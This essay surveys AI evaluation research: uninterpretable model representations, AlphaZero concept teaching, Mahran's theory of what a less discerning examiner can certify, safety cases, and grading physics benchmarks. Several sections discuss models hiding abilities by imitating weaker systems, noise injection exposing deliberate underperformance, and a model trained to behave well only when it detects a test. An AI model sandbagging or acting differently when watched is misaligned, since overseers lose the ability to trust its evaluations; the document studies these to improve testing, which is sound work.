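In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) move the dispute from imaginary aliens to existing machines. They suggest that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and they call these distinctions *xeno-representations*. The idea goes beyond superhuman abilities or strange goals, which people could describe in ordinary words.

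While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. A *representation* is a pattern in those numbers that reliably tracks something and affects what the model does next. For example, researchers have found a direction in the space of activations associated with refusing requests. Removing it makes the model refuse much less, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

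In that case researchers know both where the pattern is and what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish *identification* from *interpretation*. Identification means locating a pattern, detecting it again and changing it with predictable effects. Interpretation means saying in human terms what distinction the pattern encodes. Identification is possible without interpretation. For example, biologists have found that sperm whale calls combine rhythm, tempo and ornamentation in structured ways, but much of what the calls are for remains unknown.

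If M is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are whatever is left over:

X = M \ H

This definition leaves open whether X contains anything. So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models, such as sentiment, location and truth. Pierucci and colleagues attribute this largely to the search methods. A researcher usually chooses a human concept, collects labelled examples of it and looks for a matching pattern, so the search can't find a concept that nobody has. This limitation weakens the evidence against xeno-representations without providing evidence for them. As Pierucci and colleagues accept, we should expect a large overlap with human concepts in any case, because models learn mostly from human writing.

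Davidson's challenge applies here too, because one can ask why an uninterpreted pattern should count as a representation at all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar worry about work on neural networks. Without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a representation. The paper suggests studying what the representation does for the system as a whole.

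Experiments with communicating agents show that people can find evidence of communication without being able to translate it. In one case that Pierucci and colleagues cite, agents trained together on a shared task developed signals that gave them near-perfect results but that people could hardly interpret. The agents' success was good evidence that the signals carried information, because the task required it. Davidson could still deny that the signals were a language.

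### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a formal argument about the limits of description. They compare the number of possible distinctions among a model's internal states with the number of descriptions people could write.

Let Z be the set of all possible internal states. In the broadest sense, every subset of Z is a property, which the states in that subset have and all others lack. If Z contained only three states, there would be eight properties, including one that no state has and one that all three have. If we treat activations as numbers with unlimited precision, Z is infinite. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings can be put in a single list, shortest first.

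No such list can cover every property, by a method due to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Pick a different state for each description on the list. Then build a new property by going down the list. If the first description applies to the first state, leave that state out of the new property, and otherwise put it in. Do the same with the second description and the second state, and so on. The new property differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. (These instructions can't themselves be on the list, or they would have to disagree with themselves.)

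The argument is valid, but it proves only that there are more possible properties than finite descriptions. It doesn't show that any trained model uses a property that has no finite description. Almost all such properties are arbitrary sets of states that correspond to nothing the model tracks. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the existence of xeno-representations as an empirical question.

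Real networks also store their activations with limited precision, so Z is finite and anyone could, in principle, describe a property by listing its states, but most properties would need long descriptions. With only 1,000 possible states, there are 2^1,000 properties but fewer than 2^101 descriptions of up to 100 bits. Nearly all the properties therefore need more than 100 bits, for the same reason that nearly all long records of coin tosses have high Kolmogorov complexity.

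Even that is a fact about possible properties, not about the ones a network uses. A trained network fits in a computer file, and that file, together with a procedure for reading off an internal pattern, is a finite description of whatever distinction the pattern draws. Every distinction a network computes therefore has a description. Whether people could understand it is an open question, which the cardinality argument can't settle because something can be describable without being understandable, as with a list of a million activations that would mean nothing to anyone.

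### How to look for one

Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose looking for patterns first and interpreting them later. A candidate pattern has to meet three conditions: researchers can find it again in a defined range of contexts, changing it affects what the model does, and attempts to label it give weak or inconsistent results even though the pattern is stable.

The second condition calls for an experiment. Let Y be something measurable in the model's behaviour, such as how often it picks a certain tool. Researchers change the candidate's activation from z to z + δ and check whether the probabilities of different outcomes change:

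P(Y | do(activation = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(activation = z))

The "do" means that the researchers set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. This separates cause from correlation, which matters because some patterns that match a human concept well have little effect on the model's computation. But almost any large change to a network's activations will disturb its output, so the researchers also need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. They should then repeat the test on new data, because a search through thousands of patterns will produce some striking results by chance.

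Researchers could also map a pattern's relations to other patterns, which would describe it in detail without translating it. They might learn that it is close to one pattern and far from another, that certain proofs, melodies and quarrels all activate it, and that suppressing it changes how the model plans.

Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples. One pattern makes it more likely that two distant words contain the same letter, which is odd but easy to state. Another responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids its expected ending, an exception to a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. People might call this "expectation violation", but the model could be using something more exact. In a more extreme case, unrelated inputs produce activations in the same region, and no known property explains why.

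The condition about labels is the hardest to satisfy convincingly. If every attempt to interpret a pattern fails, people may have no concept for it, or nobody may have thought of the right one yet. Similarly, a low score on a universal test may show only that the examiner hasn't found the right interface. The definition also depends on the concepts people have now. A pattern nobody can interpret this year would leave X if somebody learned the concept next year, so it matters whether people can learn concepts from machines.

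### Four grandmasters and a chess program

Some evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and reached a superhuman standard without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from its trained network, although the program could have developed entirely different ones. Minsky would have predicted this, because AlphaZero faced the same problem as human players under the same rules.

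The overlap isn't complete. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from its deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. Accuracy could also fall simply because the network discards a familiar concept once it has used it.

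Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then tried to teach them. For a given position, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before choosing one. The team compared its activations along the chosen line with those along a worse line, and searched for a direction v satisfying

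v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations on the better and worse lines. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one that used as few activations as possible. Such a direction stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases, though nobody has said what. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

The team then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they kept a concept only if it was easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

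Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
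|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. This detour, which seems to waste time, exposed the opponent's king by drawing the pawn forward. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

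Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles in the group share. But learning a technique from examples is more like living in Wittgenstein's strange country than reading its dictionary, and the grandmaster who studied these puzzles improved from none out of four to two out of four.

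The evidence is suggestive but thin. There were only four participants, and the puzzles before and after may have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters may have simply learned to look for strange moves. A control could test this by having some players study AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concept. Schut and colleagues ran that control on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more with the relevant positions, but they didn't run it on the grandmasters. The filtering selected concepts that a learner could pick up, so the grandmasters' success is little evidence that people could learn the concepts it removed. The grandmasters had also spent their lives on the same game as the machine. People might find it much harder to learn a concept from a field where they lack such experience.

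### Whether networks converge

A truly alien mind would be unlikely if all capable learners developed similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in design and one learns from images and the other from text.

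Researchers compare two networks by giving them matching items, such as photographs and their captions, and measuring how similarly the networks arrange them. Some measures compare the whole arrangement. Others compare only each item's nearest neighbours, for instance whether both networks place a cat next to a dog.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, then measured similarity again to estimate how much would arise by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. The networks didn't agree on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian"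 hypothesis that networks converge on which things are close to each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the global and local measures differ in what they compare, as well as in how much of the arrangement they cover. Their contrasting results may therefore not mean that networks agree locally and disagree globally. Still, networks do agree about which items are neighbours. Any account has to explain this agreement, and an examiner could use it to place an unfamiliar pattern among familiar ones.

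Agreement between networks offers less reassurance about human understanding. The networks learned from pictures that people took and text that people wrote, so they may agree partly because their training data came from similar human sources. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that two networks could converge on the same distinction without any person having a concept for it. The networks' agreement would then make the distinction easier to identify, but no easier to interpret.

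### Measuring an ability that nobody can describe

An examiner can measure an ability without settling these disputes. When Schut and colleagues looked for advanced concepts, they compared two versions of AlphaZero whose strengths differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. Anyone can check that figure by counting wins and draws, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can say what the stronger version had learned.

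This works because anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who has won. A test of an alien ability needs an outcome that people can recognise without sharing the examinee's concepts, such as a won game, a working bridge or a correct prediction. An examiner with access to the examinee's activations can also suppress an uninterpreted pattern and measure how far the score falls. If the score fell sharply, and random changes of the same size caused no similar drop, that would show that the ability depends on the pattern.

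With an unlabelled pattern, the examiner cannot say where the skill will apply. Someone who knows that a program is good at exposing the enemy king can guess which positions will suit it, but without that knowledge the examiner has to try new cases and has no reason to expect the results to extend much beyond them. The score and the experiment would also both miss any distinction that changed a model's behaviour in a way nobody thought to measure.

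## What an examiner can certify about a more discerning examinee

The horse Clever Hans reacted to head movements so slight that the people testing him never noticed them. He was more discerning than his examiners in that respect, and they couldn't tell this from his answers alone. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks what an examiner can establish about an examinee that may detect differences the examiner misses.

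Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because examiners may not have found the right way to bring it out. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Mahran adds a limit that comes from what the examiner can perceive, so better questioning can't remove it.

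### Agents as ways of sorting inputs

In Mahran's theory, a *stimulus* is anything an agent might receive, such as a prompt, a picture or a situation. The *percept* is what the agent registers of it. If two stimuli produce the same percept, the agent can't tell them apart. Grouping the stimuli by percept divides them into what mathematicians call a *partition*. A colour-blind person, for example, groups together some red and green cards that other people would separate. The partition records the agent's *discrimination*, which is the set of differences between stimuli that it can detect.

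The theory rests on one axiom, that an agent's behaviour depends on a stimulus only through the percept. If P(s) is the percept of stimulus s, and E is the agent's rule for turning percepts into replies, then

reply to s = E(P(s))

An agent gives the same reply to any two stimuli it can't tell apart, so an examiner must give the same mark to any two answers it can't tell apart.

Examinee B's partition *refines* examiner A's if B can tell apart every pair of stimuli that A can. B is then at least as discerning as A. If B also detects differences that A misses, Mahran calls B "sharper". Often neither partition refines the other, because each agent detects a difference that the other misses. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents that are built differently.

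### An example with four stimuli

Four stimuli are enough to show how the theory works. Here they are worked solutions to a problem, as in a larger example of Mahran's:

| Stimulus | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | sound |
| 2 | 3 | flawed |
| 3 | 8 | sound |
| 4 | 8 | flawed |

Examiner A reads only the final answer, so its groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Examinee B reads everything and can tell all four apart. Examinee C can judge reasoning but doesn't register the final answer, so its groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

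Mahran's *echo test* measures discrimination directly. The examiner sends a stimulus and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from what it sent. If examiner A sends solution 1 and can't tell it from solution 2, it will accept either in return.

B can pass by returning 1 whenever it receives 1 or 2, and 3 whenever it receives 3 or 4. An examinee able to read only final answers might give the same replies, so A cannot discover that B also noticed the flawed reasoning.

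C has no such option. Suppose A sends 1 and then 3. Both give C the same percept, so C must reply to both in the same way. Replying with 1 or 2 fails when A sends 3, and replying with 3 or 4 fails when A sends 1.

A can find this out only by sending 1 with 3 or 2 with 4, two of the six possible pairs. If A had sent 1 and 4, C could have answered both correctly. The failure also doesn't make C less discerning than A overall, since C can detect flawed reasoning and A can't.

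### A floor without a ceiling

Two theorems extend the example to any number of stimuli. Both concern tests with a rule that determines which replies are acceptable. A test is *gradable* by an examiner if the rule treats any two stimuli alike when the examiner can't tell them apart.

The first theorem is *emulation from above*. If B's partition refines A's, B can behave exactly like any agent that perceives only what A perceives. The proof constructs the imitation. Each of B's groups lies inside one of A's, so there is a rule h that converts B's percept into A's by discarding the extra detail. To imitate an agent that replies E(P_A(s)), B replies

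E(h(P_B(s)))

The two replies are the same because h(P_B(s)) equals P_A(s). B can therefore pass every test A can grade, as long as each stimulus has at least one acceptable reply.

The second theorem, *detection from below*, is that an examinee will fail at least once if the examiner sends it two stimuli that it can't tell apart and no reply is acceptable for both. The theorems point in opposite directions because an agent can ignore a difference it detects but can't respond to a difference it doesn't detect.

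An examinee that passes the echo test on every stimulus must therefore be able to tell apart every pair of stimuli that the examiner can. Passing shows that the examinee is at least as discerning as the examiner, but not whether it is more discerning, or by how much.

Mahran proves that an examinee able to pass A's echo test can also pass any other test that A can grade, however clever, again provided that each stimulus has an acceptable reply. Passing one of those other tests therefore reveals nothing more about the examinee's discrimination. The proof doesn't cover whether the examinee can work out correct answers, which matters a great deal for hard problems.

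A failure is informative only if the examinee was trying to pass and knew what the examiner would accept. In the example, an examiner who treats failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would wrongly accuse C and clear B, which is hiding what it can do. Mahran therefore recommends that anyone testing a method for detecting concealment include a control group of honestly weak systems, whose abilities match those the concealing systems appear to have. Without that control, a method that only detects weakness can appear to detect concealment.

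Mahran compares the first theorem to a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell about experiments. Anyone with the results of an experiment can add noise to them, but someone with only the noisy version can't recover the original. The new step is to apply this one-way relation to an examiner and an examinee, which makes a test result depend partly on the examiner's own perception.

### Harder questions and sharper examiners

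Harder questions demand more of the examinee but don't improve the examiner's perception. If examiner A set much harder problems but still read only the final answers, A would learn nothing about whether B can recognise a flawed argument, however well B did. Mahran points out that the examiner gets no warning of this, since a pass looks the same whether the examiner is adequate or too coarse for the job.

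If A learned to follow the reasoning, it would be able to tell all four solutions apart. B could then pass only by returning the solution it received, and passing would prove that B can tell sound reasoning from flawed. The change in the examiner would have raised the minimum ability that passing proves.

The sharper examiner still can't establish an upper limit on B's ability. If B keeps returning 1 for both 1 and 2, it now fails on 2, just as an examinee that reads only final answers would. A sees the same failure whether B is hiding an ability or lacks it. More generally, it follows almost immediately from the definitions that no examiner can distinguish two systems by their behaviour if they reply identically to everything.

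Sharper examiners are more useful when the imitation is imperfect, because an examiner who knows how the weaker system would behave may notice replies that don't match. Mahran predicts that spending more effort on the examiner can improve detection, but spending more on the examinee won't unless it disrupts the imitation. This prediction still needs to be tested by experiment.

An examiner can become more discerning without becoming cleverer. Mahran allows an agent to include its tools, so a person with a proof checker counts as a different examiner from the same person without one. With the checker, the person can distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones that they could not tell apart alone.

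Asking the examinee what it can't do is a poor substitute. An honest agent can't report a difference it never notices. If a dishonest agent claims to detect a difference that it doesn't, an examiner who can detect the difference can refute the claim by sending both stimuli. But an agent that falsely denies detecting a difference can respond to both stimuli in the same way.

Inspecting the examinee's internal states also provides one-sided evidence. If an instrument gives different readings for two stimuli, the internal states must differ. Equal readings don't show that the states are the same unless the instrument preserves all their detail. For instance, a search for unfamiliar concepts in a network might find nothing because the instrument merged the patterns that would have revealed them.

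Examiners also have blind spots that they can't find unaided. Certifying that an examiner perceives enough for the task would require a more discerning examiner, who would need to be certified in turn. An examiner can learn that another agent is more discerning if that agent gives visibly different replies to two stimuli that look identical to the examiner. But the examiner can't tell from those replies alone whether they are right.

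### Panels of examiners

Several limited examiners can together detect more than any one of them. Add an examiner O that reads only the reasoning, so that its groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. A and O can each distinguish only two groups, but together they identify every solution:

| | O finds the reasoning sound | O finds the reasoning flawed |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the answer 3 | solution 1 | solution 2 |
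| A reads the answer 8 | solution 3 | solution 4 |

In Mahran's full example, the final answer can be any digit from 0 to 9. One examiner can sort the twenty solutions into ten groups and the other into two, and together they can tell all twenty apart. Combining examiners may matter most for an examinee at the frontier of ability, because there may be no single examiner discerning enough for the task.

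The *join* of several partitions separates two stimuli whenever at least one of the partitions does. A new examiner therefore improves the panel's discrimination only by separating a pair that no existing examiner separates. Asking one examiner the same question a hundred times does not improve discrimination, although averaging the verdicts may reduce random error. A third examiner with the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} would differ from both A and O but add nothing, because A and O together already separate every pair.

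The panel also has to use what its members perceive. If only one of five examiners can detect flawed reasoning, a majority vote may discard the one distinction that made the panel more discerning. Mahran's theorem gives the most a panel could detect, and a badly organised panel will detect less. Researchers have to measure how much real AI judges differ from one another.

The same reasoning applies to one examiner with several sources of information. Suppose an examinee controls what one source shows but can't affect the others, and the examiner rejects any combination of readings that no real situation could produce. The examinee can then hide only differences that all the other sources miss. For example, if a model falsely reported that it never went online, the report would conflict with a network log that the model can't alter.

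### What the theory idealises

Mahran assumes that perception is exact and that the same stimulus always gets the same reply. Real systems often include randomness, so C might escape detection by luck. Say it replies to solutions 1 and 3 with a random choice, and let p be the chance that the reply is acceptable for 1. The chance that it is acceptable for 3 is at most 1 − p, so C passes both with a probability of at most

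p × (1 − p) ≤ 1/4

Repetition guards fairly well against random replies. If the examiner sends each solution ten times and C chooses independently each time, the chance of passing all twenty trials is at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Mahran leaves open how far the theorems extend to gradual perception, where a person may find two shades of green almost identical and still guess correctly slightly more often than chance. The theorems exclude agents that remember earlier stimuli, because such an agent might answer the second of two identical-looking items differently from the first.

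To establish the floor, the examiner must send every stimulus within the scope of the claim. It can easily do this with four solutions, but it can't send every prompt a language model might receive. The theory also doesn't give the number of stimuli an examiner must try before it can expect to find a pair that the examinee confuses, so even the floor is uncertain in practice.

The most serious limitation for language models is that Mahran's definition counts copying as perception. A system that can repeat its prompt word for word can reply differently to every prompt, so by this definition it can tell all prompts apart, whether or not it understands any of them. Mahran acknowledges that such a system is never less discerning than its examiner, so passing the echo test proves very little about it, and its wrong answers show a lack of competence rather than a lack of discernment. Many language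 models can copy ordinary prompts, so the detection theorem is of little practical use for testing them with text. It may be more useful with pictures or sound, if a model compresses its input and loses details that a person would notice.

The theorem about emulation has a different weakness. It proves that a suitable rule exists, but the examinee may be unable to find it or carry it out. To pass for a weaker model, a system has to know which mistakes that model makes and how its own replies look to the examiner. Models fine-tuned to imitate a weaker model's ability profile have matched it only approximately. A poor imitation doesn't prove concealment, because an honest system could produce the same replies. The examiner needs to know independently which mistakes honest weak systems make.

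### Problems the examiner can't solve

In C-test ONE, a modest language model composed certified problems that stronger models failed. This may seem to conflict with Mahran's theory, because if perception limits judgement, it isn't obvious how an examiner could learn about abilities greater than its own.

This is because the test measures competence, while the theorems are about discrimination. The hard part of continuing the snooker sequence is working out the sequence's rule. The examinee doesn't need to detect anything the examiner misses, since both can read every term. Mahran's theorems skip this step by allowing an agent any rule for turning percepts into replies, including one that happens to continue every sequence correctly, and they leave open whether the agent could compute that rule.

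The examiner can still recognise a correct continuation, because it only has to compare the model's five terms with the correct five. If a model repeatedly gives the right terms for problems of this kind, chance is a poor explanation, and the examiner has shown that the model can do something the examiner cannot. Similarly, a person who could never have found a proof can use a proof checker to confirm that a machine has found one.

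Failing a test doesn't prove that an examinee lacks the ability being tested. On the C-test attempts it didn't refuse, Claude Fable 5.1 got an average of 86% of the terms right before its first mistake, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered every time. The comparison favors Fable because it refused mostly hard items, but it shows that counting refusals as failures can greatly understate what a model can do. Hernández-Orallo notes that a refusal is not evidence that the model couldn't have solved the item.

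A limit on the length of replies can have the same effect. GPT-5 nano reached its limit of 8,000 tokens without giving an answer on 73 of its 213 attempts, and it might have solved some of those items with more room. Hernández-Orallo tested this explanation for Claude Sonnet 5 by doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the share of unfinished replies didn't fall (it was 23% with the lower limit and 25% with the higher). This makes the limit a less plausible explanation for Claude Sonnet 5's failures, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, or the same explanation for other models.

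### Claims that a model lacks an ability

The difference between proving that a model has an ability and proving that it lacks one matters most when someone argues that the model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. Developers make this claim in a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on the model's behaviour in tests must rely on the assumption that the model was cooperating.

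Failures can still make an ability less likely without ruling it out. Let q be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let m be the probability that it would fail the tests even so, whether through poor questioning or concealment. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure

P(ability | failure) = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 50%. If m is 10%, a failure reduces the probability that the examinee has the ability to about 9%. If m is 50%, the probability falls only to about 33%. If the examinee perfectly imitates a weaker system, m is 100% and the probability stays at 50%. The strength of the safety case therefore depends on evidence about m, which the failed tests don't supply.

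Developers do make claims of this kind. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists the possibility that these abilities are stronger than it believes as a limitation of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, so their agreement depends heavily on a judgement about what the models can't do. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

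Such judgements become harder to support as models start passing the tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic then based its conclusion about their abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which may have been informative but was a different kind of evidence from a failed test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagrees with Anthropic's August report on the same subject. It accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

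Examiners can get better evidence by changing the model instead of only questioning it. Mahran discusses work by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of language models. Models performing at their true level got predictably worse. Models instructed to underperform improved in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. In other experiments, researchers trained models to hide an ability, and further training on a few good examples often recovered it. These results don't contradict the theorem about perfect imitation, because the altered model is a different agent.

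A model may still have an ability that such methods fail to uncover. Training a model to reveal an ability usually requires examples of it in use. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, people can't supply examples of something no person knows how to do, so these methods are weakest for abilities unlike any that humans have.

Tests of a model's conduct face a similar limit. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a model can recognise signs that it is being tested, its good behaviour in a finite set of tests is consistent with many different dispositions. To show that this is possible in practice, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt clearly signalled a test, and its behaviour became less reliable when the signal was only implicit. The experiment does not measure how common this behaviour is in models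 that were not trained to show it.

An examiner can sometimes prove that a machine lacks an ability, but only by knowing how the machine works. Suppose a machine has to sort red lamps from green ones, and its camera records only brightness. If a red lamp and a green lamp are equally bright, the machine receives the same input from both and can't tell them apart. An examiner who has checked the camera and ruled out other sources of information knows that the machine can't sort the lamps reliably, whether or not it cooperates. Nobody can yet determine most of a large language model's abilities from its design in this way.

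## Grading answers that no human can check in full

An answer key works only if the people who wrote it make far fewer mistakes than the examinee. In theoretical physics, this is no longer true for the best models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a leading expert in the field about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. It first seemed to have missed several more, but when the team consulted the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right in each of those cases.

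Even the one remaining failure isn't clear-cut. No model solved the question, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, but the intended solution involves some play on the question's wording. The team also found after the final runs that two other questions had left a convention unspecified, so it accepted whichever convention a model had chosen.

### How often the key is at fault

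For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors the reviewers classified, 194 were in the benchmark, such as a wrong solution or a missing assumption. In another 95 cases the grading program rejected a correct answer, and only 19 errors were the model's.

One problem is to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth, of the same weight P, rests on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. Another problem is to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two results differ by a factor of four.

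| Benchmark | Questions before and after review | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

Some of these increases come from dropping questions. On HLE-Physics, Sol's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, but its number of correct answers went from about 96 to about 91. The reviewers removed 86 flawed questions, having looked for flaws only among questions that Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. A flawed question would have stayed in if Sol happened to match the answer key. CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, gives better evidence because the reviewers kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired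 29 of them, and used the same grader before and after.

Errors in an answer key become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on five of 100 items and a model is wrong on one other item. They disagree on six items, and the key is wrong on five of those. The model scores 94%. A model that made no mistakes would score 95%, and a model could score higher than that only by repeating some of the key's errors.

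The specialists found their mistakes because a strong model's answers differed from theirs, which led them to recheck the calculation. When the model's answer and the answer key contain the same mistake, nobody has a reason to recheck it.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Going back to the calculation is practical because checking a solution often takes much less work than finding one. For example, someone looking for a factor of 829,348,951 by trying the prime numbers in order has to try 999 of them before reaching one that works, 7,919, but can confirm the answer 7,919 × 104,729 with one multiplication.

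A wrong answer can be even easier to expose. If a machine proposed the factors 7,919 × 104,723, we could reject them from the last digits alone, because 9 × 3 ends in 7 and the number being factored ends in 1.

Some answers have no short proof that a person could read, but an examiner may still be able to check them by asking questions. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this idea in 1985 as the *interactive proof*. A *verifier* with little computing power asks a *prover* with a great deal of it questions that will almost certainly expose a false claim.

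Suppose an examiner can't tell a red card from a green one and wants to know whether the examinee can. The examiner holds one card in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the cards, and shows them again. The examinee then says whether the cards were swapped. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time, so their chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the examiner can be nearly certain that the examinee sees a difference, even though the examiner can't see it. This works because the examiner knows whether the cards were swapped, and the examinee can find out only by telling them apart.

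Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved in 1990 that a fast verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if solving the problem might take an astronomical amount of time. The method is hard to use in practice because the problem needs an exact mathematical statement and the prover may need enormous computing power to answer the verifier's questions.

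A second prover can make the verifier's work easier. If two machines give different results for a calculation with a million steps, the verifier can ask both for their intermediate result at step 500,000. If those results match, the verifier searches the second half for the source of the disagreement, and otherwise the first. After about 20 such questions, only a single step is in dispute, and the verifier can work it out alone. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, who showed that a limited verifier can settle disputes of this general kind for a broad class of problems that it couldn't solve itself. In the example, though, at least one machine has to give the correct results, because there is no disagreement to trace if both make the same mistake.

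### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can leave all the checking of a proof to a program called a *proof assistant*. Lean, the best known, requires the theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. People, automated tools or AI systems can produce the proof by any method. Lean's *kernel*, a small part of the program, then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results by one of a few fixed rules.

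An examiner therefore has to trust the kernel but not the machine that wrote the proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect and for others to rewrite independently. The examiner also has to know what the proof assumes, because an author can leave a gap in a Lean proof and mark it with the word "sorry", or add a new axiom that makes the theorem easy. A careful examiner can catch both by using Lean to list every axiom the theorem depends on, including the one that stands in for a gap.

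Marro and colleagues doubt that this solves the grading problem. They argue that when an AI system writes a formal proof too long for people to inspect, people must trust the system they meant to evaluate. That seems wrong for the proof itself, since the kernel checks every step as strictly in a long proof as in a short one. Their argument is stronger for the theorem, because the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

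Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets "positive" in the formal version, a machine can refute that version in one line, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would rightly accept the refutation, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's claim. It is just as easy to write assumptions that contradict one another. Any conclusion then follows, and the machine gets credit for proving something about an object that can't exist.

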